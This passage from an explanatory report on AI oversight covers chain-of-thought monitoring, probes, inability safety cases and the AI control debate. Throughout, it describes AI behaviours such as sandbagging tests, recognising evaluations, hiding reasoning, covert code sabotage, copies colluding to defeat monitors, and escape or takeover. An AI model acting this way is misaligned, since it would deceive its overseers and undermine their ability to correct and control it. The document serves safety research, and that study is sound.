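The report from those interviews, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues' *Loss of Oversight*, finds that current methods depend on properties that today's AI systems happen to have and future ones may not:

| Property that overseers rely on | What could weaken it |
|---|---|
| Models reason in readable text | Stronger unwritten reasoning, training that shapes the text, or latent reasoning |
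| Models have a limited ability to game tests | Models recognise a test and change their behaviour |
| Models store memories and exchange messages in text | Memories stored as lists of numbers, or weights that keep changing while a model is in use |
| People can interpret the concepts inside a model | Those concepts change during reinforcement learning |

The report identifies more than twenty ways oversight could get worse. It rates their likelihood and severity only for the period before AI fully automates AI research and development, so the ratings don't cover systems far beyond human ability. Developers don't routinely measure many of the properties that oversight depends on, so they could lose some of their oversight without noticing.

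Jordan Taylor, the report's lead author, personally thinks that overseers can usually catch today's AIs when they deliberately do bad things, either by reading their reasoning or because the AIs admit it. He thinks overseers can also usually find hidden aims that a model is aware of having, but that hidden behaviours the model is unaware of are much harder to find. He worries that the present may be "easy-mode" compared with what is coming.

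Developers can also damage the chain of thought while trying to make a model safer. If they penalise the coding agent whenever its reasoning mentions sabotage, the agent may learn not to sabotage anything, or it may learn only not to mention it. The overseer will read reasoning that doesn't mention sabotage in either case. Taylor and his co-authors therefore recommend keeping the most informative evidence out of training, so that it remains an independent check. This can be difficult even for a developer that never scores the reasoning. Korbak and colleagues point out that the same weights usually produce both the reasoning and the final answer, so training the answers to look good may also change how the reasoning looks. Showing the reasoning to users could let them report problems, but it could also pressure companies to make it look harmless.

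The experts disagreed about what could replace readable reasoning. They disputed, in part, whether watching a model's actions, with safeguards such as blocking or undoing suspicious ones, would be enough to prevent harm. If it is, developers can rely less on evidence that the model itself is aligned. Many experts thought that, with enough effort, training models to be honest about their behaviour could become a central method of oversight, but they disagreed about whether this honesty would carry over to real use. An AI waiting for a treacherous turn would have an incentive to be honest in training.

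### Asking one question of the activations

Everything a model computes passes through its activations, including reasoning that it never writes down. Overseers can therefore examine the activations when the text is incomplete, but it is hard to work out what the numbers mean.

A probe answers a single question about them. To build one for deception, researchers record a model's activations while it produces many honest answers and many deceptive ones, then search for a pattern that separates the two groups. A *linear probe*, the simplest kind, gives each activation a weight and adds them up:

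$$s = w_1a_1 + w_2a_2 + \dots + w_ka_k + b.$$

Here $a_1$ to $a_k$ are the activations, and researchers choose the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ so that deceptive examples score high and honest ones score low. When the model is in use, a score above a set level raises an alarm. Probes take little compute, because the model has already computed the activations and the probe only computes a weighted sum of them. According to Taylor and his co-authors, developers have started to use linear probes in some products.

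A probe learns whatever separates the deceptive examples from the honest ones in its training data, which may not be deception. If the deceptive examples all come from role-playing games, it may learn to recognise role-play. The probes in UK AISI's sandbagging game raised false alarms over harmless habits. Researchers have few, if any, confirmed examples of a model hiding a malicious aim of its own, so they have to train probes on staged deception and hope real deception looks similar.

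A probe may also stop working if the model's internal concepts drift after the probe is built, so Taylor recommends measuring whether they drift during reinforcement learning. Using probes also requires some prediction, because the overseer has to decide in advance what to look for. A probe for deception may not detect that the coding agent is working out who reviews its files.

### Turning activations into words

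Other tools show what a model is representing without the overseer having to choose a question. Suppose someone asks a model for the currency of the country where Mozart was born, and it answers "euro". Its middle layers may represent "Austria" even though it never writes the word. A tool that displayed "Austria" would reveal a step that the answer leaves out.

Anthropic's *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, is a tool of this kind. A Jacobian is a table showing how much each result of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. The J-lens averages such tables over many positions in text to get one fixed conversion for each layer. Researchers apply that conversion to the layer's activations and read the result as a list of tokens, which suggests the concepts the model is representing.

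Some of the tokens are spurious. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, explain that some positions in the text add so much noise that they corrupt the average. Their improved version, the J++ lens, sorts the activations at each layer into clusters, calculates a separate table for each cluster and learns how much weight to give each one, which in practice mostly means discarding the clusters that give poor results. The J++ lens also filters out spurious tokens. In their tests, it showed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably, though Anthropic presents the work as preliminary.

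An overseer who gets a list of words still has to guess how they fit together. "Reviewer", "Friday" and "skip" could come from a plan to avoid a code review or from a thought about someone's holiday. The newer Anthropic tool that helped in auditing games writes whole sentences, which are easier to understand but can still be wrong, and the overseer has no original text to compare them with. Researchers can test such a tool on models in which they planted secrets. They can also change the activations that supposedly represent a thought and see whether the model's behaviour changes as expected, but neither test shows that the tool's sentences are right in a new case.

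Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, once aimed mainly to explain completely how they work. In the December update, Lindsey writes that this has proved difficult, and that the team now puts more effort into work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. Translating a model's internal activity into text is proving more manageable, and tools that do this are the basis of monitors that Anthropic already runs on models in use. Lindsey says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary defence.

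He expects them to be useful in investigations too, which often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. An investigator has time to check a translation against the logs and reruns and reject it if it doesn't match, but a monitor that has to block an action before it does harm does not.

OpenAI is in a similar position. Tomek Korbak, then a member of its technical staff, wrote after Astra's release that chain-of-thought monitoring "has no good substitute now", according to The Stack. Taylor recommends research into which monitoring methods are likely to fail together. A company that adds a probe to its chain-of-thought monitor gains little if both depend on the model thinking in human concepts, because a single change in training could weaken both.

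## Capability thresholds for successful concealment

Developers who can no longer count on reading a model's reasoning can instead try to show that it is safe because it isn't yet good enough at hiding for its aims to matter. They test the abilities that concealment needs, mainly situational awareness and *stealth*, the ability to get around oversight without raising suspicion. They then choose a level of ability and treat any model below it as unable to do serious hidden harm.

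The concealment threshold depends on the overseer and the setting as well as the AI, so developers who try to find it by measuring only the AI usually have to make assumptions about the other two.

### The inability argument

A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe to use in a stated setting. An *inability argument* is a safety case which says that the AI could not cause the harm even if it tried. In 2025 Mary Phuong and other researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published one about *scheming*, the covert pursuit of aims that conflict with what the developers intended. It concerned the model Gemini 2.5 Pro. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examine it in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. In outline, it runs as follows:

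1. A misaligned model would have to scheme to cause severe harm.
2. Scheming on that scale takes both basic situational awareness and stealth as good as that of the most skilled people.
3. Gemini 2.5 Pro does badly on tests of these abilities, so it lacks at least one of them.
4. It therefore cannot cause severe harm by scheming, whatever its aims are.

The argument doesn't require proving that the model's aims are good, which is much harder. It also has redundancy, because a model that lacks either ability is safe. Suppose the model has both abilities, and each set of tests has a 20% chance of missing the one it looks for. If the two sets fail independently, both will miss only 4% of the time. But if the model deliberately does badly on both, they fail together, and the second set adds no protection.

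The second step sets the level by analogy with employees. Ordinary company oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over their employer, so an AI under similar oversight would need to be about as stealthy as those people to succeed.

### What the tests measured

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes three kinds of harm its tests are meant to guard against: sabotage of code, research and decisions. In one stealth test, the model works in customer support and has to resolve as many tickets as it can. Breaking the rules would save time, but a separate system occasionally checks for violations and penalises them. To score highly, the model must understand how the checks work and exploit them.

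The situational-awareness tests measure whether a model can reason about itself as a program running in a particular environment. In one test, the task requires a longer answer than the model's settings allow. The model can succeed only if it detects the limit and changes its settings.

In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro solved three of the eleven situational-awareness challenges and one of the four stealth challenges, and Google DeepMind concluded that it was below the threshold. Outside testers had reported that the model had a substantial tendency towards strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. Google DeepMind replied that severe harm was still very unlikely because the model was not capable enough at stealth and situational awareness.

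Three months later, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) reported that the next model succeeded almost 100% of the time on three situational-awareness challenges that no earlier model had solved consistently. It was inconsistent on the others and no better at stealth, so it stayed below the level that triggers closer study. But as a model gains situational awareness, the argument loses one of its two supports and comes to depend entirely on the four stealth tests.

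Google DeepMind's results for Gemini 3 Pro used 50 attempts, which is enough to show that a model seldom succeeds but not that it almost never does. If a model fails a task $n$ times in a row, the highest success rate $p$ still compatible with that record, at the usual 95% confidence, satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05.$$

For 50 failures, $p$ is about 6%. The bank in the earlier example could accept at most a one in 10,000 chance of hidden harm, so it would need about 30,000 failures in a row to be equally confident that the chance is that low. Even then, the result would apply only to tasks like those in the test.

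### Six reviewers look for a counter-example

Barrett and colleagues reviewed the 2025 safety case as if a company would rely on it to decide whether to deploy a model. Six people each spent about a day a week on it for three months, using a method from safety-critical industries such as aviation. They praised Google DeepMind for publishing the argument and its tests, then set out to show that the system was not safe.

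Their most important objection is to the analogy with employees. They found no worked examples or formal analysis behind the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, and two accidents count against it. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In each case, a single change to an important system got past the ordinary checks without any stealth and did its damage before anyone could stop it.

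How much this weakens the inability argument depends on what "severe" means. The safety case doesn't define it, but Google DeepMind elsewhere describes severe harm as consequential enough to significantly harm humanity. By that standard, Knight Capital's loss doesn't count and CrowdStrike's outage probably doesn't either. The reviewers used a lower bar, which includes losses above $1 billion, and only CrowdStrike's outage meets it. The accidents therefore don't show that an unskilled schemer could cause a catastrophe, but a malicious coding agent with access to a widely used product could clearly do great damage with a change that looks like an honest mistake, and would need much less stealth than the most skilled humans have.

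The reviewers add that AI systems are harder to oversee than employees, partly because of their speed and scale and because many copies may fail in the same way at once. A model under test could also weaken a company's safety systems, leaving an opening for its successor to cause harm.

The reviewers also judged the test results to be moderate evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not match the stealth of top humans on the tasks Google DeepMind had designed, but only weak evidence that it could not do so in real use. They reached the same verdicts on situational awareness. The safety case had not ruled out sandbagging, and it was unclear whether its claim covered only the model or also the tools and stored memories the model might have when deployed.

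Google DeepMind clarified its main claim for the reviewers before they started and had the chance to comment on a draft of their review. The closest thing to a reply is in the safety case, where Google DeepMind had already discussed several of these objections and concluded that the argument would still hold for the near future. The reviewers respond that the safety case neither quantified the remaining risk nor explained why that risk was acceptable. They could not tell whether it had influenced the decision to release Gemini 2.5 Pro or was only a research exercise. If it was research, some of their complaints about missing engineering documents are harsh, but their objection to the analogy is still valid.

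### From a test score to a decision

A threshold affects what a company does only if something follows when a model crosses it. Google DeepMind has changed both its thresholds for hidden behaviour and their consequences:

| Threshold | What a model at this level can do | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental Reasoning Level 1 (before April 2026) | Understands its setting and gets round *basic* oversight well enough that Google DeepMind cannot rule out its significantly undermining human control | Automated monitoring of the model's reasoning |
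| Instrumental Reasoning Level 2 (before April 2026) | The same, even when overseers monitor its relevant outputs, including its written reasoning | Still under research |
| Stealth and Situational Awareness tracked level (since April 2026) | Almost word for word the same as Level 1 | Regular assessments of the remaining risk, and extra safeguards on risky internal uses if that risk is unacceptable |
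| AI research thresholds (since April 2026, in this form) | Has substantially accelerated AI progress, or can fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI | A safety case before release or risky internal use, and tighter security |

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* called the first two thresholds exploratory and did not tie them to any rule about acceptable risk. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's new AI safety guidelines* noted that the company had no settled answer for models at Level 2. The April 2026 version of the *Frontier Safety Framework* requires that once a model reaches the lower threshold, the company must find the remaining risk acceptable before releasing the model or putting it to risky internal use.

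The new version has no equivalent of Level 2, the threshold most relevant to concealment, which described an AI that could hide from an overseer who was reading its reasoning. The most serious thresholds now concern how much AI research a model can do, which is easier to observe because a company can see whether its own research has sped up. But a model could become good at hiding before it can replace a research team, and it would then get regular risk assessments without a full safety case.

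Google DeepMind can still accept a model at the tracked level if it judges the model very unlikely to have the tendencies that would make it dangerous. The company is then relying on evidence about the model's aims rather than on the model's lack of capability, and a malicious model would try to distort that evidence.

Anthropic has combined the two kinds of evidence from the start. Its *2025 Pilot Risk Report* (2025) claimed that Claude Opus 4 was unreliable on very complex tasks, was weak at deception on complex tasks, and had no consistent dangerous goals. For each claim, Anthropic considered whether deception by the model could have significantly distorted the evidence. The overall case could survive the failure of one claim, but a sufficiently deceptive model could undermine all three. Anthropic also warned that it lacked high confidence in how well its tests had brought out the model's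 ability to deceive.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)* (2026) reports that, as of August 2026, the company's two most capable general models had reached none of its thresholds. The company used a broader method for Gemini 4 Argon, a more capable model released that autumn. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses the model against the tracked and critical levels, but also evaluates the overall risk of losing control and, separately, the model's alignment.

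### Failing on purpose

Every inability argument treats failure on a test as evidence that the model lacks the ability. That is reasonable if the model is trying its best, but a model that is good at concealment can hide its ability by failing on purpose. Stealth tests are especially vulnerable to this, because the models that have the ability being tested are also the best able to fake the result.

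Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that its new model could hide serious harm, and a 3% chance that it both could and would. Suppose also that a model without this ability always fails the tests for it, a model that has the ability and tries its best fails 5% of the time, and a malicious model that has the ability always fails on purpose. The developer runs the tests and the model fails.

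The chance that the model has the ability drops from 30% to about 6%, so the tests seem to have worked well. But the chance that it is both able and malicious is now

$$\frac{0.03}{0.70 + 0.27 \times 0.05 + 0.03} \approx 4\%,$$

which is slightly *higher* than before. The tests have ruled out most of the capable models that would have done no harm and none of those that would.

This example assumes that a malicious model can always fail convincingly. That requires it to recognise the test, work out what an honest failure would look like and keep its results consistent across many tasks. But this is probably easier than hiding serious harm from people who are looking for it. *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (2026) cites research in which language models strategically underperformed and hit target scores, either because they were instructed to or because researchers had trained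 them to hide an ability behind a password.

Let $c_s$ be the capability a model needs to fake a low test score convincingly, and $c^*$ the concealment threshold. If $c_s$ were above $c^*$, the tests would still be reliable when a model became dangerous, and developers would get a clear warning. If $c_s$ is below $c^*$, a model between the two can already fake its scores but cannot yet do serious hidden harm. Its developer may keep seeing low scores as the model passes $c^*$.

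Evaluators can rarely tell from scores alone why a model did badly. On one of the stealth tests in November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro did much worse than the older Gemini 2.5 models. Models often get worse at particular tasks from one version to the next, so this is weak evidence of anything, but a model that was sandbagging (deliberately underperforming) could produce the same result.

Recognising a test can also make a model deceive more than it would in ordinary work. A reader's comment on *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* refers to a finding that models which noticed a test sometimes behaved more safely and sometimes less. In the less safe cases, a model could conclude that it was being tested on its ability to deceive and ought to pass. Developers therefore can't correct for test recognition by assuming that every model is worse than it looks.

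### Getting a true score

Developers can try to train the underperformance away, as the auditors did with Cedar in UK AISI's sandbagging game. They can do this on a separate copy that they never deploy. If the copy improves because it has learned something new, the measurement will overstate the original model's ability, which is the safer error.

Training a copy of the model on correct examples works less well for testing concealment than for testing hacking or mathematics, because somebody has to show the copy a successful deception. People can produce examples at their own level, but they cannot demonstrate a kind of concealment that they could not think of. A developer could instead reward the copy whenever it gets past a simulated overseer, and measure how good it becomes. But this would deliberately create a model that is better at deceiving overseers, and the developer would have to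 keep it secure.

A second approach is to leave a margin for error. Google DeepMind treats a model as possibly having reached a critical threshold unless it can rule that out. It also sets *alert thresholds* below the critical ones. If a model stays below the alert threshold, the company assumes no model it builds before the next round of testing will reach the critical one.

The size of margin needed depends on how wrong the tests may be and how fast models improve. If $\hat c$ is the measured capability, $s$ the amount by which the tests understate it, $g$ the growth in capability per month and $\tau$ the number of months until the next tests, a developer needs

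$$\hat c + s + g\tau < c^*.$$

Only $\tau$ is fully under the developer's control, and Google DeepMind says it may test more often if progress exceeds its safety buffer. Developers can estimate $g$ roughly from past models, but nobody has measured $c^*$. A sandbagging model makes $s$ large without revealing it. A margin therefore protects well against unintentional errors, such as badly designed tests, and less well against a model that deliberately scores low.

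Allowing for capability growth is also difficult, because capabilities can jump in a single release. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, three situational awareness challenges went from unsolved, or solved only occasionally, to almost always solved. A margin based on steady improvement could be too small for a jump like that, especially if the dangerous ability depends on several skills and appears only when the last of them is in place.

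The third approach is to forecast from earlier models. They were probably too weak to fake their results, so their scores should show roughly how stealth rises with general ability. If a new model is much more capable overall but scores far below that trend on stealth, the developer has a reason to investigate before trusting the score. A careful model could still avoid attention by staying close to the trend, and so could a model whose earlier versions had already lowered the trend by underperforming.

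Developers also use forecasts to avoid full testing. In July 2026 Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) said that the new model was unlikely to reach any critical threshold because Gemini 3.1 Pro had not reached one in February. The company judged that Gemini 3.6 Flash had no meaningful new abilities in the areas its framework covers, and ran additional tests only for hacking. Yet the same document reports that the new model scored 49% on a benchmark of long software projects, compared with 12% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The judgement may well have been right, since writing good software isn't the same as hiding harm in it. But code sabotage is one of the three dangers the stealth tests exist for, and a fourfold improvement on long projects seems relevant to it. The company did run a separate frontier-safety evaluation for the later Gemini 3.7 Flash.

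These three approaches fail for different reasons, so a developer is better off using them together than relying on any one. All three still depend on the assumption that the developer at some point tested models that could not yet deceive it. That assumption is harder to defend for models that regularly consider whether they are being tested than it was in 2025.

### A range that moves

The threshold depends on how much risk an operator will accept, so even a perfect measurement of a model's abilities would not give one threshold for everybody. A cautious operator can pass the threshold while the AI is still much worse at hiding than the overseer is at catching it. Suppose the contest between the AI and the overseer follows the rating formula that Engels and colleagues borrowed from chess. An operator who can accept a 10% chance of hidden harm reaches the threshold when the AI's rating for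 hiding is still about 380 points below the overseer's rating for catching. One who can accept only a 1 in 10,000 chance reaches it at 1,600 points below. The formula is unlikely to be accurate at such extremes, but the gap between the two operators does not depend on its details.

The threshold also varies with the task. The coding agent may be unable to slip a harmful change into a short program that two people will read, but able to hide one in a large update to a billing system or covertly steer the company's choice of experiments. A single pass or fail for the model, or an average over many tests, doesn't show this variation.

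Better oversight raises the threshold. Google DeepMind's tracked level refers to *basic* oversight with no additional safeguards, so a model that reaches it might still be unable to get past a good monitor. The old Level 2 would have been a higher level on the same scale. The threshold can also fall, for instance if models do more of their reasoning without writing it out and a monitor that used to catch them can no longer do so.

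The capability threshold for concealment can also fall when a developer changes how a model is deployed. Barrett and colleagues criticize the 2025 safety case for applying to "internal deployment" without specifying which of Google's roughly 185,000 employees would use the model or for what. A model that is safe as an assistant to a small research team may not be safe with permission to change Chrome or Android, where one accepted change can reach a very large number of people. Similarly, if a company gives its coding agent long-term memory and lets small changes go live without review, the agent may cross the threshold even though its weights and test scores haven't changed.

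## How AI control discussions place the limit

AI control researchers plan for models that have learned to hide what they do. They assume that a model is malicious and wants to get past its overseers, then ask whether it could do so under the safeguards its operators actually use. They don't expect such safeguards to work at every level of capability, and much of the dispute about their work concerns what people could achieve before the safeguards fail.

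### Planning for a disloyal AI

Redwood Research's *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled* compares control to the way careful companies treat their staff. A company can't be sure that no employee is working for a rival, so it sets up its systems to withstand a few who are. An AI developer that does the same suffers a disaster only if both its attempts at alignment and its safeguards fail. If each had an independent 10% chance of failing, the chance of both failing would be 1%. The combined risk may be higher, because an AI that can fool tests of its aims probably has a better chance of fooling a monitor.

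Control succeeds if operators catch a malicious AI, or if the AI never finds a safe moment to act and does useful work for years. Operators therefore need to know whether the AI could do serious harm before they noticed, not what it wants. Redwood considers this much easier to test than the AI's motives, because good behaviour may be an act, whereas testers can take the AI's side, look for ways to cause harm and estimate how often they would work. In *How to evaluate control measures for LLM agents?*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues propose grading models by how capably they could subvert oversight. They expect that a convincing control safety case for superintelligent agents would require research breakthroughs.

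Operators still need an AI they can trust to do most of the monitoring. The only way Redwood knows to confidently rule out scheming today is to use a model too weak to scheme, such as GPT-4. This applies the inability argument to the monitor instead of the model it monitors.

### Useful before uncontrollable

Redwood calls an AI *very dangerous* if it could cause an existential catastrophe without countermeasures. A *transformatively useful* AI could substantially reduce the risk from later AIs, probably by speeding up research and some other work greatly, perhaps thirtyfold. An *uncontrollable* AI is so good at evading safeguards, or at sabotaging tests of them, that controlling it isn't feasible. Redwood expects developers to build AIs that are both very dangerous and transformatively useful before they build any that are uncontrollable, and it proposes control for the period in between.

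Human operators can no longer catch a malicious AI once it gets too far ahead of the people and weaker AIs they can trust to help them. Buck Shlegeris, chief executive of Redwood Research, gave an example in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. He imagined a company with 1,000 research staff and 100,000 copies of its newest AI, each running 16 times as fast as a person. The copies would do as much work as 1.6 million people, or 1,600 for each member of staff. If the company ran ten times as many copies, the share of their work that staff could check would fall to a tenth of what it was.

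Redwood Research considers an AI with skills far beyond human level in one of a few areas, mainly hacking, persuasion and the manipulation of scientific results or arguments, a greater danger to control than large numbers of AIs, which it doesn't think make control impossible on their own. Human level here means what a team of people could do with good tools and months to work. If such a team can't understand how a piece of code works, reviewing the code won't protect against the AI, and testers who play the AI's role will probably miss attacks it could find.

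Redwood doubts that the earliest transformatively useful AIs will have skills like these, because it expects ability in the dangerous areas to rise at roughly the same pace as general ability. The results of 2026 only partly fit that expectation, because AI systems found new attacks on cryptographic schemes but still did badly at tasks that require judgement. However, the attack on HAWK was easy to recognise once found, even though it was hard to find.

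In online discussion, Redwood's researchers have said they expect control to be useful for AIs about as smart as a competent software engineer, and for AIs that match or beat top scientists at nearly everything. They think control will probably be starting to fail by the time AIs are slightly smarter than any human, unless it turns out to be easy or developers do it very well. Shlegeris told 80,000 Hours that control probably still helps with "moderately superhuman" AIs, a phrase he admitted is vague, but that it may stop working soon after that.

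These are judgements, and Redwood says its optimism comes mostly from thinking through many cases. They also depend on how AIs reason. Shlegeris said that the AIs that automate AI research probably pose little risk if they can still do their cleverest thinking only in readable text, because overseers can read their plans. He expected developers to lose this advantage quickly if progress was fast. GPT-6 Astra's skill at unwritten reasoning suggests they may have begun to lose it.

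### Three ways for control to run out

The AI researcher Lukas Finnveden pointed out in an online discussion of sabotage tests that people use "control fails" for quite different events. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood then distinguished three. For the company with the coding agent, they would look like this:

- **The tests are sound and say the agent is unsafe.** Testers find that one in five of the harmful changes it could attempt would get through, and no safeguard lowers that figure without making the agent nearly useless.
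- **The company stops trusting its tests.** The agent plans so much better than the testers, or is so good at failing on purpose, that a reassuring result no longer means much, and the company knows this.
- **The company trusts tests that are wrong.** They put the risk at one in 10,000 when it is really one in five.

Only a company with misleading tests carries on in the belief that it is safe. If $\hat P$ is the risk the tests report, $P$ the true risk and $r$ the most the company will accept, its position is

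$$\hat P < r < P.$$

Greenblatt expects developers who do the work well to get some warning before they rely on badly wrong test results. Either sound tests will show that the system is unsafe, or the developers will notice that the tests are no longer trustworthy. Operators can judge, to some extent, whether their tests should work. They can also make the tests more cautious, for example by assuming that the AI plans better than it appears to. More cautious tests are easier to trust, but they will classify some safe systems as unsafe.

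The condition that developers do the work well may not hold. In 2026 operators took months to notice some unrequested actions that no AI had tried to hide. Even when good tests put the chance of a catastrophe from a scheming AI below 1%, Redwood Research thinks the real figure is probably more like 5–20%, because testers may overlook an attack or underestimate the AI. If there is a one in ten chance that the AI is scheming, the overall risk is 0.5–2%, while the company believed it was under 0.1%.

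### When safety costs more than developers will pay

In all three cases the company would use any safeguard that worked. David Duvenaud, who worked on Anthropic's sabotage tests, expected a different crisis, in which a developer could be confident in its model only with expensive safeguards or unacceptable amounts of oversight, while its competitors were about to deploy something similar anyway. A developer might also adopt expensive safeguards that its own staff then find ways around.

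Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes developers as willing or able to sacrifice only a limited amount of an AI's usefulness for safety. The limit on control is therefore partly economic. A company that spends little on overseers and restrictions will stop being able to catch a malicious AI that hides what it does at a lower level of AI capability than a company that spends a lot.

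Shlegeris told 80,000 Hours that he used to think solving the risk from AIs able to replace AI researchers would take some deep insight. He said he could now list about 40 measures, none of which seemed very hard, that together would probably remove most of the problem. But he had become much more pessimistic about how many of them companies would have the time or appetite to implement. He had stopped thinking about the most rigorous versions of control, which might have supported a safety case, because he no longer found it plausible that anyone would use them.

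*ControlConf 2026* (2026), a summary of a conference that Redwood co-hosted in April, reports the same hypothesis from the opening talk: the field is limited by how much capability companies are willing to give up, not by a shortage of techniques. People who develop safety techniques may overrate them, but the incidents of 2026 support the hypothesis, because the remedies mostly used existing capacity.

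### Why not align the AI instead?

Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's superalignment team before he moved to Anthropic, argues against replacing alignment with control in *Should we control AI instead of aligning it?* He supports control as an extra safeguard because a monitor is cheap, has almost no downside and might catch a model that is less aligned than its developers think. But he objects to relying on control to get work out of a model that developers already know they can't trust.

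His reason is that they couldn't tell how much safety they had gained. The testers might not think of every strategy open to the AI, or might fail to bring out its full ability, particularly at vague tasks such as sabotaging research, where success is hard to define. He is also unsure how well control would work on superhuman models. He concludes that it is better to build an AI that people can trust than to try to contain a dangerous one.

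Redwood accepts most of this. Its 5–20% figure is an estimate of how far such tests might be wrong, and it agrees that developers will eventually need alignment. But developers who choose alignment also have to test whether it worked, and Redwood considers that harder, because a malicious AI would behave well in those tests. A reader of Leike's essay suggested making control tests more reliable by giving the AI advantages it would not have in use, such as full knowledge of the safeguards and a private place to think. If the AI still couldn't get past the safeguards, operators would have a better reason for confidence, provided it was really trying.

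Leike also wrote that control added little value at the time because models did not yet pose much risk of misalignment. That claim is harder to defend now that METR has concluded, in 2026, that agents inside AI companies could plausibly start a small rogue deployment.

### Research that only looks good

In *The Case Against AI Control Research*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that even perfect control of early AIs would leave most of the danger in place, because it comes from the much stronger AIs that follow.

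In the story Wentworth considers most typical, a company asks its AI how to align a superintelligence. The AI produces "slop", his term for work that looks fine at first glance but is wrong. The researchers can't test the plan without building the superintelligence, so they believe it and go ahead. The AI hides nothing and has no goals its operators would reject, so a monitor looking for malice would find none. Adding intermediate generations of AI doesn't help because, as in nested oversight, every step has to succeed. Each generation must be safe to use and must also produce alignment research that works.

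Wentworth thinks 2–20% is a sensible estimate of the chance that an early AI schemes successfully. A simple sum shows why he isn't more worried about it. If $a$ is that chance and $b$ the chance that a later AI causes a catastrophe, people avoid both with probability

$$(1-a)(1-b).$$

Suppose $a$ is 20% and $b$ is 90%. The chance of avoiding both is 8%, and perfect control of the early AI would raise it only to 10%. Halving $b$ instead would raise it to 44%.

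Shlegeris replied that these were reasonable points about control's limits, but that he still wouldn't give control less than, say, 20% of all AI safety research effort. He thinks that stopping early AIs from escaping or massively sabotaging research is robustly good. He also counts getting useful research out of a scheming AI as part of control, although Redwood had mostly studied how to prevent sudden disasters. In the sum, he expects control to lower $b$ as well as $a$, because unsabotaged alignment research is more likely to work.

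Wentworth and Shlegeris largely agree about which AIs pose the most danger. Shlegeris told 80,000 Hours that most of the risk of an AI takeover probably comes from AIs smarter than the ones he works on. They disagree about scheming in early AIs. Wentworth expects it to be either unlikely or easy to fix compared with other problems, and Shlegeris expects the opposite. Eight months after their exchange, Wentworth wrote that they had identified this crux but never debated it.

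Evidence from 2026 supports part of Wentworth's story, since models did much better at work a computer can check than at designing evaluations for METR. But METR's staff recognised that the work was poor, while the researchers in Wentworth's story are fooled. That is more likely when researchers are in a hurry and the AI's training has rewarded it for convincing them.

### Can anything weaker stop a superintelligence?

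Wentworth's objection would lose much of its force if control could work even on a superintelligence. In *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers whether it could. He explains that the main difficulty is that an advanced AI might use strategies people could not have thought of, or could not recognise as harmful while they were under way. With AIs around human level, people may be able to recognise every such strategy even if they could not have invented it. That would remove the main difficulty, though overseers would still have to check enough actions quickly enough.

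Carlsmith thinks overseers of a superintelligence would need superhuman help, both to recognise its strategies and to block them in advance. In an earlier version of the essay, he examined the idea that only a superintelligent agent can stop another one. If that is true, the agents guarding a superintelligence are as dangerous as the one they guard, because a group able to contain it could take over if they all cooperated. Carlsmith finds the idea worryingly plausible but not certain.

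Shlegeris compares AIs with human spies to show why cooperation between AIs is such a problem. He guesses that less than 1% of Google's employees are spies. If an employee proposes something sensitive and a randomly chosen colleague reviews it, the chance that both are spies is less than one in 10,000. Copies of one AI, however, are probably either all scheming or all honest. If there is a 1% chance that the model is scheming, there is also a 1% chance that both the proposing copy and the reviewing copy are, which makes the check at least a hundred times weaker.

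Carlsmith suggests that superhuman help could come from the combined work of people and AIs that are weaker, more specialised or less able to act on their own, rather than from a superintelligent agent. The program that checks Lean proofs is a small example, but it needs a precise specification, which would be missing for most of what a superintelligence could do. Carlsmith considers it extremely dangerous for overseers to have to rely on AIs that might be cooperating with the one they are watching.

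He therefore expects restrictions to be most useful for AIs short of superintelligence, and thinks developers will need a mature science of shaping AIs' motives by the time they build anything more capable. Restrictions could still help after that by making a takeover less likely to succeed, which gives an AI that would dislike the consequences of failing more reason to cooperate.

### What the extra time buys

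None of these writers thinks control will hold against an arbitrarily capable AI, so the value of control depends on what people do before it fails. In an exchange with Shlegeris, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, said control was unlikely to give humanity much more time before somebody built a very powerful unaligned AI. He thinks the hard part is working out how controlled AIs could bring about a worldwide halt to dangerous development or unprecedented progress on alignment. He rarely saw people who took up work on control think about either, and they mostly seemed to come up with commercial uses for AI.

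Shlegeris said he was more optimistic about finding something useful for controlled AIs to do, but had no strong opinion on whether control was better than trying to stop people from building catastrophically dangerous AI. When a reader asked what that useful thing would be, he said Redwood had not yet written up its answer, which he considered all right but not great.

Greenblatt gave Habryka a fuller answer in a dialogue, *How useful is "AI Control" as a framing on AI X-Risk?* Controlled AIs could help align AIs well enough for people to hand over to them, or develop ways to control and align stronger ones. A company and a government could also use the advantage these AIs gave them to keep anyone from building more powerful systems for a long time. Greenblatt thinks developers should have such a plan in advance and start the work now.

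There may not be much time for it. If it takes $d$ years to set up the safeguards, and the research would take $W$ years without AI help but goes $k$ times as fast with it, the whole project takes

$$T = d + \frac{W}{k}.$$

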